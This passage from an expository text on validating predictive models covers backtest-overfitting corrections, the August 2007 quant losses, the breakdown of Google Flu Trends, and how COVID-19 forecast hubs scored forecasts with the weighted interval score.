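1. Put the daily profits of all the strategies in a table, with a row for each day and a column for each strategy.
2. Cut the rows into 16 consecutive blocks of equal length. With four years of data, each block is a quarter of a year.
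3. Choose eight of the blocks. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. Find the best strategy in those eight blocks, and see where it ranks among all the strategies in the other eight.
5. Repeat for every choice of eight blocks, and count how often the winner ranks below the median.

If the winner's success was pure luck, it should fall below the median about half the time. For the best of the 8,800 rules on random prices, this probability of overfitting was 55%. Bailey and colleagues then added a real effect to the random prices by raising returns on the first five days of each month. The best rule now had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much higher than before, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%. The method could therefore tell apart two backtests with similar Sharpe ratios. However, it only compares strategies with each other, so if all of them are equally good, the ranking is mostly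 noise and the probability of overfitting is high, even though any of them would make money.

Purged cross-validation, which López de Prado developed, addresses leaks between training and test data. If a model predicts returns over the next 20 trading days, the outcome of a training record from the week before the test period depends on prices inside the test period. Purging deletes such records. An embargo also deletes records from a short stretch after the test period, because markets may still be reacting to events in it. The method is needed when researchers train on data from both sides of a test period, and it does not correct for the number of strategies they try.

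### What the corrections assume about time

These methods estimate how much of a score came from the search or from leaks, and they assume the rest will last. The lender in the earlier example tried only one approval rule, so a correction for multiple trials would not have changed its ten-year record.

The calculation of minimum backtest length assumes that each year is an independent draw from the same distribution. On that assumption, 24 years of data are enough for a search over a million strategies. But a longer backtest reduces the role of luck only by including older data, which, as with an expanding window, may not reflect current conditions.

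The deflated Sharpe ratio allows for returns that aren't normally distributed, but it assumes one true ratio for the whole period. Newer theory still makes this assumption. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) allows for the tendency of turbulent days to cluster, but its results require strictly stationary returns, which means that the probabilities behind the returns don't change over time.

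The block method can detect a change within the data, because a strategy that worked only before the change will do badly in many of the splits. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that it can't account for a change after the data end. It also ignores the order of the blocks. A strategy that was far ahead of the others in the first 15 blocks and stopped working in the last would still win and rank highly in nearly every split. Its probability of overfitting would be close to zero, although an investor who started using it the next day would earn nothing.

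### How real strategies did afterwards

The economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tracked portfolios built from each of 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict which shares would do better than others. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2013, published in a journal in 2016) compares the portfolios' later returns with their returns in the original study's sample. Returns were 26% lower between the end of that sample and the study's publication, and 58% lower after publication.

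The gap before publication helps separate luck from the market's response. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop as an upper limit on the effect of searching, since some investors may have already found the same pattern on their own. They attribute the other 32 points to investors who learned of the research and traded on it. Returns fell less in shares that are risky or expensive to trade, which supports this explanation. Returns also fell most for the variables with the highest original returns, but this fits either explanation, because very high returns are more likely to be partly luck and also attract more traders.

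If the 97 variables had mostly been flukes, their returns should have dropped to near zero once the samples ended. A 26% drop suggests that most of them reflected something real, which is better than one would expect from Bailey and colleagues' warnings about published backtests. The larger decline came after publication. None of the corrections above would have predicted it, because it came from a change in the market, not an error in the original statistics.

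Results were much worse on Quantopian, a website where members of the public could write trading algorithms and backtest them as often as they liked. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with their later performance. According to LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, the backtests covered 2010 to 2015, and the later period ran from June 2015 to February 2016. Individual backtest measures explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in later results, and algorithms with higher annual returns in the backtest tended to have slightly lower ones afterwards.

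That is weaker evidence than it appears, because the later period lasted only eight months. Even if nobody had overfitted and the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had differed with a standard deviation of 0.5, luck over those eight months would have held the explained share to about 8%. The study therefore shows that a good backtest on Quantopian was a poor guide to the next eight months, but not how much of the problem was overfitting and how much was noise.

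Corrections for selection also depend on the backtest itself being right. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) notes that a strategy can pass every such correction and still get materially different Sharpe ratios from different backtesting programs. The corrections are becoming more necessary as AI systems take over the search for strategies. In *VST* (2026), AI agents produced 852 candidate portfolios, and the best 20 had a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71, which the paper describes as inflated by selection.

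### August 2007

McLean and Pontiff also found that once a predictor was public, returns on its portfolio moved more closely with those of other published predictors, as one would expect if the same investors were buying all of these portfolios. Such crowding can be dangerous even when every strategy is sound.

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer suffered unprecedented losses, while the S&P 500 ended the week slightly higher. Many of these funds were market-neutral, meaning they bought shares they expected to do well and sold short an equal value of shares they expected to do badly. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. A general fall in prices should therefore cost a market-neutral fund little, because its gains on the shares it sold short roughly offset its losses on the shares it bought.

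Khandani and Lo (2007) argue in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* that one or more large funds of this kind closed their positions quickly. The speed suggested a forced sale, perhaps because lenders to a fund with losses elsewhere had demanded more cash. An invented example shows how the damage could spread. A fund with $100 million of its investors' money owns $400 million of shares and is short another $400 million. A larger fund with the same positions starts to close them, selling the shares both funds own and buying back those both have shorted. If the shares they own fall by 2% and the shares they have shorted rise by 2%, the smaller fund loses $16 million, or 16% of its capital. To return to its usual ratio of positions to capital, it must close $128 million of positions, which pushes prices further against every other fund that holds them.

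Khandani and Lo didn't have the funds' positions, so they inferred this from hedge fund returns and simulated strategies. A later version of the study, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), used portfolios built on five common ways of valuing shares, along with records of individual trades. They found signs of funds reducing their positions through July, a brief burst of selling on the morning of 1 August, and a longer one on 6 August from the market's opening until 1 p.m. From 8 August, market makers, who normally buy what others are eager to sell, also pulled back. The pattern fits forced selling well, but who sold first, and why, remains conjecture.

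These losses are better explained by the amount of borrowed money in the same positions than by selection bias. Many of the strategies had made real money for years, and a more honest count of trials would not have marked them as flukes. A fund could see its own holdings but not its competitors', and its backtest drew on years when fewer funds had held those shares. The price history contained no example of so many funds trying to exit those positions at once. A fund could have examined that case in a stress test, but only if somebody had thought to assume that its competitors owned the same shares.

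Even a backtest that included August 2007 could understate the risk. Khandani and Lo's simulated market-making strategy lost heavily in one week that month but was profitable before and after it, so a backtest that keeps trading throughout shows the losses followed by further gains. A fund whose lenders forced it to sell during that week would have taken the loss and missed the recovery.

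## Google Flu Trends: a strong historical fit that did not last

In November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, a website that estimated the level of flu in the United States from Google searches. The official figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects doctors' reports on the share of visits that involve flu-like illness. The CDC took one to two weeks to publish its figures, while Google needed about a day. The model did very well on past data, including data its designers had held back. Within six months of the launch it missed the start of a pandemic, and a revised version later overestimated flu levels for two years.

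### How Google chose the search terms

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe an automatic procedure:

1. Count the weekly searches for each of the 50 million most common queries, and divide by all searches in the same region that week.
2. For each query, fit a model that estimates the CDC figure from that query alone. With nine regions, this took 450 million models.
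3. Rank the queries by how closely their estimates followed the CDC figures in weeks left out of the fit.
4. Add up the top queries, one more at a time, and stop where the total gives the best estimates.

The best total used 45 queries. If *P* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness and *Q* is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries, the final model is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{Q}{1-Q} + \varepsilon$$

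The program ranked queries without any information about which ones concerned flu, but the top 45 were all on flu-related topics such as remedies, symptoms and complications. Queries lower on the list had a weaker connection to flu. The top 100 included searches about high school basketball, which is also popular in winter, and adding the 81st query, "oscar nominations", made the estimates much worse.

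On the data used for fitting, from September 2003 to March 2007, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC figures across the nine regions. The designers then tested the model on 42 later weeks, up to May 2008, and the correlation was 0.97. This was a proper out-of-time test because those weeks had played no part in selecting the best of 50 million candidates. Such a selection can inflate the score on the data used to make it, as it does for trading strategies.

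The test had three limits. It covered little more than one winter, so the nine regions were not nine independent trials. At that time the CDC published regional figures only during the flu season, so neither the fitting nor the test included a summer. Correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together, so estimates that were always double the true values would still have a correlation of 1.

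### The pandemic of 2009

When a new flu strain, H1N1, reached the United States in April 2009, the Flu Trends estimates were far too low. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned of the opposite error, that worried but healthy people might search more in a pandemic and push the estimates too high. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found that Flu Trends picked up only 3% of the flu-like illness above the normal level for the time of year nationally in the spring wave. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while the Flu Trends estimate for the state peaked at 1.4%.

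Google launched a second version that September, fitted partly on data from the first months of the pandemic. It used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old list. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, reports that the old model's estimates had a correlation of 0.29 with the CDC figures in the first wave, compared with 0.95 for the new model. The new model's result is not a test of its predictions, because the model was fitted partly on data from that wave. The autumn wave was a better test, and the new model did fairly well, estimating a national peak of 7.1% against the CDC's 7.7%.

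Olson and colleagues calculated a correlation of about 0.95 for the old model in the first wave, even though it missed nearly all the extra illness. Cook and colleagues' figure was 0.29, probably because they left out the two weeks with the heaviest news coverage, which included the national peak. A correlation that changes this much when two weeks are left out is a poor way to judge a surveillance system.

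### Too high in 100 of 108 weeks

The second version worked reasonably well until the summer of 2011. Lazer et al. (2014) reported in *Science* that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. For the week starting 13 January 2013, it estimated that flu-like illness made up 10.56% of doctor visits, while the CDC figure was 4.52%.

In January 2012, Flu Trends estimated 2.86% and the CDC reported 1.74%, so the estimate was already 64% too high. *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, still treats 2012–13 as the exception, because this error, the largest in any week before that season, was 1.13 percentage points. The error was small in percentage points only because there was little flu at the time.

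Copeland and colleagues also say that the size of an epidemic matters less than when the season starts and peaks. Flu Trends was also poor at estimating this timing. According to Olson and colleagues, it put the start of both the 2011–12 and 2012–13 seasons eight weeks too early, and the peak of the 2012–13 season three weeks too late.

Their comparison of the two versions shows how much of the historical fit survived. The numbers are R², the share of the variation in official figures that the estimates explain:

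| Area | First version, fitted period | First version, afterwards | Second version, fitted period | Second version, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Even these numbers overstate the model's accuracy, because R² here, like correlation, ignores errors of scale. For the 2012–13 season by itself, the national R² was 0.90, although Flu Trends showed 2.7 times as much excess illness as the CDC data did.

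Google revised the model again for the 2013–14 season. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks and that its peak was about 30% above the CDC's (*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, 2014). In October 2014 Google announced a model that would take in CDC data during the season. All earlier versions had used those data only for training (Stefansen, *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, 2014). Ten months later Google closed the public site and offered its data to research institutions instead (*The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, 2015). The company told MobiHealthNews that it had not lost confidence in the data's accuracy (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

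### Why the estimates went wrong

Lazer and his co-authors called the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". They point out that with 50 million queries and only 1,152 data points, some queries were bound to match the flu by accident. The basketball searches are weak evidence that it detected winter, because the cutoff at 45 had excluded them. The breakdown by Cook and colleagues is better evidence, because 76% of the searches that the first version counted were about complications such as pneumonia and their symptoms, related diseases such as strep throat, or antibiotics. These searches presumably rise with winter infections of many kinds. In 2009, searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well below the level expected from the amount of flu, while "symptoms of flu" kept tracking it closely.

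Season can't fully explain the errors, however. The first version's estimates were still far too low in the autumn wave, when the time of year was no longer unusual for flu. The new strain mostly affected younger people, and they or their parents may have searched for different things. Season also explains little of the overestimates from 2011 to 2013, which came from a later version that relied much less on searches about complications and had a summer wave in its training data.

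For those years, Lazer and his co-authors mainly blame changes in Google's search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, which could lead someone who looked up the flu to look up flu treatments too. In February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Each change could produce more flu-related searches per sick person. If β₁ in the formula is 1 and sick people start to search twice as much, an estimate of 3% rises to 5.8% with no change in the amount of flu.

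This is a regime change in the measuring instrument, or concept shift in the terms used earlier. Even if the disease behaves exactly as before, the same reading no longer means the same thing. The CDC's measure can change too. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would have raised the CDC's figures for a given amount of flu.

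The timing supports the search engine explanation, because the long run of overestimates began two months after the first change. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold also rose and fell with the model's errors. But Google never published the list of queries, so nobody outside the company could check whether the affected searches were in the model.

Google blamed heavy news coverage in 2012–13, which Copeland and colleagues argue led healthy people to search for flu-related terms. Flu Trends had a filter for sudden spikes in searches, but its designers had built it for bursts of three to seven days, not a surge that lasted all season. They had seen news coverage affect searches in 2008, when the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries and searches for it rose immediately.

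Lazer and his co-authors reply that news coverage can't explain two years of overestimates, and that the second version had coped with the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic. The first point is strong, but the second is weaker because Google had fitted that version on data from the bird flu scare and the pandemic's first wave, so only the autumn of 2009 was a live test.

Copeland and colleagues' figures for January 2013 help to divide the blame. They refitted the model on data from 2003 to 2012, and also tried Elastic Net, a method that gives each query its own weight and so limits the damage if one of them surges. The last column adds a simple baseline, the CDC figure from two weeks earlier:

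| Week starting | CDC | Flu Trends | Refitted model | Elastic Net | CDC two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 6.20% | 6.07% |
| 13 January | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% | 4.65% |
| 20 January | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% | 4.33% |

Refitting removed about 40% of the error. That part probably came from changes that had already happened by 2012, which is consistent with a gradual change in the search engine or in search habits. The rest came from something new that winter, as Google's explanation implies, from a weakness of the method, or, most probably, from both. The public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

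### Two-week-old data as a baseline

In those three weeks, the old CDC figure was more accurate than every version of the model, including those Google built later. Flu was fairly level for most of that time, which favors a "no change" forecast, and the CDC figures first published may have differed slightly from the ones used here. But Lazer and colleagues found the same over a much longer period. Flu Trends had an average error of 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a model that used only lagged CDC data and the week of the year. Even three-week-old CDC data was more accurate than Flu Trends.

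Search data still had something to add. A model that combined the two sources had an average error of 0.232, lower than either alone. If *F* is the CDC figure and *G* the Flu Trends estimate for a given week *t*, the combination is

$$F_t = \alpha + \beta_1 G_t + \beta_2 F_{t-2} + \beta_3 (G_{t-2}-F_{t-2}) + \beta_4 (G_{t-3}-F_{t-3}) + \text{week of year}$$

The terms in brackets are Flu Trends' recent errors. Because these errors persisted from week to week, a model can lower today's estimate if the one from two weeks ago was 3 points too high. The correction lags while the error is still growing, but it doesn't require knowing what caused the error. In 2013–14 the third version of Flu Trends had an average error of 0.211, compared with 0.085 for the combination. Thirty weeks of national data were too few to establish the difference, but it was statistically significant across the regions.

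Google had its outcomes within two weeks, while the lender in the earlier example had to wait a year. But for six years Google didn't use those outcomes to correct its estimates during the flu season. Cook and colleagues said in 2011 that Google would update the model every year, but Copeland and colleagues report that it did not, because the 2009 version kept performing well.

Dependence on official data weakens the case for such a system. Stefansen hoped Flu Trends would help countries with no official flu tracking, but a model can't be corrected without official figures. Olson and colleagues note that Google set it up only where good surveillance already existed. New York City's emergency departments already reported about as fast as Flu Trends, and more accurately.

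### Forecasts from search data since then

Later researchers mostly kept using search data but gave up the fixed model. Santillana et al. (2014) proposed a version that reselects its queries and refits every week as CDC data arrive.

In *Compressing Search with Language Models*, Google researchers Mulc and Steele (2024) estimated flu levels from searches alone, as Flu Trends originally did. They used a language model to turn about two million cold and flu queries into a numerical summary of each week's searches. Trained on data from 2019 to 2022, their system estimated flu levels in the 2022–23 season with an average error of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.99. Earlier methods that also used lagged official data were about as accurate, though they were tested on other seasons. Mulc and Steele tested their system on only one held-out winter, much like the test in which Flu Trends reached a correlation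 of 0.97, and they recommend caution and further testing.

Google Trends, the public tool that most researchers use, has also changed how it collects data three times, in 2011, 2016 and 2022, according to *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025). The tool shows zero when too few people searched for a term. In February 2024, the share of zeros for the same 161 terms rose from 64% to 84% between two downloads a fortnight apart, so a backtest's result could depend on the day somebody downloaded the data.

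Djorno and colleagues tested how search data affects forecasts of flu hospitalizations one week ahead, using data from October 2022 to April 2024. Adding raw search data to a simple model raised its squared error by 54% nationally. After they grouped similar terms, smoothed out noise and removed long-term trends, the search data cut the error by 58%. The test was retrospective, and over 80 weeks only one of two significance tests supported the national improvement. The evidence from the states, where the average cut was 24%, is stronger.

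Results for COVID-19 are just as uneven. In *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, Velichko and Mahmoud (2026) found that searches for "loss of smell" reduced errors in forecasts of reported cases by about 10%, while searches for "covid test" made forecasts of the share of positive tests slightly worse. In the earlier studies they review, searches about loss of smell rose one to three weeks before reported cases in some places and periods, but at the same time or later in others, especially after news coverage had taught people that it was a symptom.

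## COVID-19 forecasts fixed before the outcome

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research teams published forecasts every week, before the outcomes were known. In the United States, teams submitted their forecasts to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC and a University of Massachusetts Amherst laboratory launched in April 2020. Teams couldn't change their past forecasts, whereas Google could revise Flu Trends after a bad season and show that the new version fitted the old data. New variants, lockdowns and vaccines kept changing how the virus spread, so this prospective test included several regime changes.

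### How a forecast hub works

A hub repeats the same steps every week:

1. Each team runs its own model on the latest figures.
2. By a deadline, it uploads its forecasts to a public repository in a common format. For deaths, the US hub asked for 23 quantiles for each of the next four weeks in each state. A quantile is a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability, so the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles mark the ends of a 95% interval.
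3. The repository records when each file arrived.
4. The hub combines the forecasts into an ensemble. Since July 2020 the US hub has mostly used the median, which means that the ensemble's 97.5% quantile, for example, is the middle one of all the teams' 97.5% quantiles.
5. When the outcomes arrive, researchers score every model against a baseline. The baseline repeats last week's figure and takes its uncertainty from the size of past weekly changes.

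Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, report that teams filed or updated 6% of the submissions they studied more than a day after the deadline. The teams said they had only corrected coding errors and had used no later data.

### The weighted interval score

The hubs needed a proper score for forecasts that consist of several intervals. They start with a score for one interval. If *l* and *u* are its lower and upper ends, *y* is the outcome, and the interval should contain a share 1 − α of outcomes, then

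$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,l-y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,y-u)$$

The first term penalizes width and the other two penalize a miss. In an example from Cramer and colleagues, a 50% interval runs from 40 to 60 and the outcome is 30. The width adds 20 to the score and the miss adds 4 × 10, for a total of 60. The same miss by a 95% interval would add 40 × 10, because the forecaster claimed to be much surer that the outcome would fall inside the interval.

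The weighted interval score (WIS) combines *K* intervals with the median forecast *m*:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{2K+1}\left(|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\, IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

A lower weighted interval score is better. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 50. The cautious one gives a 50% interval of 40 to 60 and a 95% interval of 20 to 80, while the confident one gives 45 to 55 and 35 to 65. If the outcome is 50, the confident forecaster scores 1.3 and the cautious one scores 2.6. If the outcome is 30, the cautious forecaster does better, scoring 10.6 against 13.3.

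The score is in the same units as the data, so it is larger in large states and during large waves. For this reason, researchers usually report relative WIS, which is a model's score divided by the baseline's, adjusted for which forecasts each team made. A relative WIS below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

### Deaths and cases in the United States

The ensemble forecast deaths well. Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models, including the ensemble and the baseline, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61, and its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, while those of three other models contained less than 35%. The ensemble was the best model for a given outcome less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location.

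The ensemble did worse when trends changed quickly. In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined separately, models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes.

Cases were much harder to forecast. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, scored about 9.7 million forecasts for the nation, states and counties. At the state level, only seven of 22 models beat the baseline. Most were overconfident, and the worst model's 95% intervals contained just 23% of outcomes.

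Lopez and colleagues also sorted each state's weeks by phase of the epidemic, using estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Cases rise when it is above 1 and fall when it is below 1. Coverage was best in the lulls between waves. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. Forecasts that gave at least a 75% chance of an increase were most common at the peaks, when the increase was ending.

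These failures led the CDC to stop posting case forecasts in December 2021. The last set it posted, at the start of the Omicron wave, had the largest errors of the period. In most places, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval even for forecasts one week ahead.

The most accurate case model, LNQ-ens1, had coverage of at least 90% at every geographic level. But its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so its record doesn't include the Delta or Omicron waves.

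Deaths were easier to forecast than cases, mainly because they come weeks after infection. Most death models used case counts, so a forecast of deaths two weeks ahead was partly about people who had already tested positive. Case forecasters had no early signal as good as this.

Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, judged the models even more harshly, using percentage errors in forecasts made four weeks ahead. About two thirds of the case models failed to beat a "no change" forecast, and ensembles as a group were no better than other types of model. The ensemble result is weak evidence against the hub's own ensemble, because the group also included several teams' own combinations of models and the hub's baseline.

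### Germany, Poland and the rest of Europe

A time stamp prevents teams from changing their forecasts, but evaluators can still choose the period or the score that suits their conclusion. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, ruled this out by registering their evaluation plan four days before the first forecasts in October 2020. (The OpenAI case below uses the same safeguard.)

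Thirteen teams took part in the first ten weeks. In early November, German cases leveled off after a partial lockdown and a change in testing rules, while many models kept forecasting growth. Almost none of them meaningfully beat the "no change" baseline when forecasting cases more than one or two weeks ahead.

*National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022), the second part of the study, covered the arrival of the Alpha variant in early 2021. Over the periods covered by both parts, the ensemble's 95% intervals for cases four weeks ahead contained 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. Accurate 95% intervals would have contained about 18. The ensemble also did not beat the baseline four weeks ahead.

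The European hub covered 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. According to Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, its ensemble beat 83% of the individual models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths. The ensemble's typical relative weighted interval score worsened from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead for cases, but only from 0.69 to 0.76 for deaths.

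### Why combining forecasts helped, and when it failed

If some models' forecasts are too high and others' are too low, the median falls between them and their errors partly cancel. A single extreme forecast also affects the median less than it does the mean. Sherratt and colleagues found that a simple mean of the one-week-ahead death forecasts would have had 1.81 times the baseline's error, compared with 0.61 times for the median.

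Giving more weight to models with a good recent record brought no consistent benefit in the US case forecasts, in Germany and Poland, or across Europe. In the German and Polish study, the weights changed a lot from week to week because the models' relative performance did. Teams also kept revising their models. A model's recent scores were therefore a poor guide to how much to trust its next forecast.

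Combining forecasts can cancel out their errors only if those errors differ. At turning points, most models were wrong in the same direction because they extended recent trends in the same case counts. Only three of the 26 US case models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that people's behavior would change during the forecast period.

An invented example shows how a new variant can mislead all such models at once. An old strain causes 900 cases a week and shrinks by 20% weekly, while a new one causes 100 and grows by 40%:

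| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old strain | 900 | 720 | 576 | 461 | 369 | 295 | 236 |
| New strain | 100 | 140 | 196 | 274 | 384 | 538 | 753 |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 | 772 | 735 | 753 | 833 | 989 |

In week 2, a forecaster who sees only the totals and extends the latest 10% fall would predict about 500 cases for week 6, half the true number. If 20 teams do the same, their median will be about 500 too. Neither strain's growth rate has changed, so someone with good data on both could have predicted that total cases would start to rise.

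Germany was in a similar position in February 2021. Public data on Alpha's share of cases were sparse, and only two of the models for Germany accounted for the variant, starting on 1 March. When one of them did, its forecasts went from the most optimistic of all to the most pessimistic. In Poland, two local teams correctly predicted the peak in early April. They later explained they had expected the government to tighten restrictions, which it did on 27 March.

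Turning points matter most to hospitals, but Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring models only on these would reward models that regularly predict dramatic changes, including when none occur. A German model was the only one to predict the upturn as early as 15 February 2021, but it had also predicted upturns earlier in the decline, when cases kept falling.

### Forecasting the same pandemic afterwards

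Anyone who forecasts the pandemic today has several advantages over the teams that did it at the time, including corrected data. Health departments later revised at least one day's count in 17% of the weekly state figures that Lopez and colleagues checked. On 24 November 2020, Poland added 22,000 cases from previous weeks to its record. Two Polish teams allowed for this, and the others did not.

Lopez and colleagues repeated their main analysis without the revised weeks and got essentially the same results, so revisions to the outcomes don't explain the poor scores. This check can't show how much better the forecasts would have been if the teams had started from corrected figures.

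Later modelers also know that new variants arrived, how fast they spread, and which kinds of model worked well. In *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this advantage by training neural networks without COVID-19 data. They used millions of examples from past outbreaks of other respiratory diseases, from simulated epidemics, or from both. In some versions, the network forecast each variant separately and then added the forecasts together.

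All eight versions beat the baseline for state-level cases between July 2020 and December 2021. Four of them also beat the hub's ensemble, which had a relative WIS of 0.81. Their 95% intervals contained 84% to 88% of outcomes, compared with 80% for the ensemble. The worst of the eight would have ranked fifth among the real-time models.

Osthus and colleagues explain why this is not a strict comparison. They used final case counts, while the hub's teams had only the figures available each week. The versions that forecast each variant separately could not have run in real time, because data on variants arrived too late. The networks never saw COVID-19 data, but researchers built the simulator after the pandemic, and their knowledge of it may have influenced the design.

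Delays in variant data can't explain the whole lead, since two of the four versions that beat the ensemble used only total cases. Hindsight in the simulator's design is harder to rule out. Osthus and colleagues trained a program to tell simulated outbreaks from real outbreaks of other diseases, and it classified over 90% of the COVID-19 data as simulated. They conclude that the simulations covered patterns missing from the older records. Such coverage would help in the next pandemic, but the program could have given the same result if the designers had built a simulator that resembled the pandemic they had just lived through.

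Variant data were also less useful for anticipating waves than the invented example suggests. They improved forecasts mostly when cases were falling or about to fall, and made little difference before and during rises.

An AI system from Google has since beaten the hub's ensemble in another retrospective test. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, used a language model to write forecasting programs and improve them step by step. For each forecast date in the 2024–25 season, the system chose a program by its performance over the previous six weeks. Its forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions averaged a WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the ensemble. This was a rolling-origin test, so the system didn't choose programs by their scores on the weeks they had to predict. But the researchers used data available on 1 May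 2025, late in the season, and designed the study when most of the outcomes were known. They also report 14 forecasting strategies that beat the ensemble, but that comparison covered only three forecast dates. As with trading strategies, some of the best results from such a search are probably luck.

### Scenario projections

Forecasters can rarely predict when a new variant will appear, but they can estimate what would happen if one did. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, asked teams for such projections three months to a year ahead. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two uncertain factors with two settings each. For example, a new variant might spread slowly or quickly, and regulators might or might not authorize a vaccine for children. Each team gave probabilities for cases, hospital admissions and deaths in each scenario.

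This resembles a bank's stress test, except that each scenario comes with a range of outcomes and their probabilities, so researchers can score it if events follow the scenario. If they don't, a large error may be the fault of the scenario and not the model. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, separated the two:

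1. They checked whether the true value of each factor fell between its two settings. If the scenarios assumed that 70% or 80% of people would get vaccinated, a true figure of 75% would pass.
2. They dropped all weeks after a variant that the scenarios hadn't anticipated came to cause at least half of US cases.
3. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenario or scenarios closest to what happened.
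4. They scored those projections by coverage and WIS, like ordinary forecasts.

Howerton and colleagues could check 19 factors, and the true values fell between the settings for 14 of them. But unexpected variants invalidated seven of the 14 published rounds, after 22 weeks on average, and Omicron made another round obsolete before its release. The last four rounds in the study all included the possible arrival of a variant that could evade immunity, and no later variant invalidated them. However, the researchers had no measured values to check these assumptions against.

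In the retained weeks and scenarios, the ensemble's 95% intervals for cases contained 79% of outcomes, while the typical single model's contained about 40%. The scenario hub mostly combined models by a different method, the linear opinion pool, which averages probabilities instead of quantiles. If one model predicts 100 to 200 deaths and another 300 to 400, averaging their quantiles gives 200 to 300, a range to which both models assign low probability. The pool gives a range of about 100 to 400, which reflects the models' disagreement.

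Unlike ordinary coverage, the 79% depends on hindsight, because Howerton and colleagues picked the scenarios closest to what happened. A health official who read the projections when they came out had four sets of numbers and didn't know which to plan for.

### The hubs in 2025 and 2026

The CDC still runs a COVID-19 hub, but it now collects forecasts of hospital admissions. Aygün and colleagues write that teams submit 23 quantiles for the current week and the next three in 52 states and territories. The CDC's flu hub, FluSight, works much like it. Thirty teams took part in the 2024–25 season, according to *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (2026), which revisits whether weighting models by past performance improves an ensemble.

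In the winter of 2024–25, the UK Health Security Agency forecast hospital admissions in England for COVID-19, flu and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), as well as norovirus cases. The agency had more than three models each for COVID-19 and flu but only one for norovirus, according to *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (2026).

Many hubs now share open software, which should let health agencies start a hub sooner in the next emergency. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (2025) suggests that the COVID-19 hub could have opened even earlier with this software. It also cites a survey in which 45 of 50 US states and territories expected predictive models to help them make decisions in their next public health emergency.

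## AI weather models and weather outside the historical record

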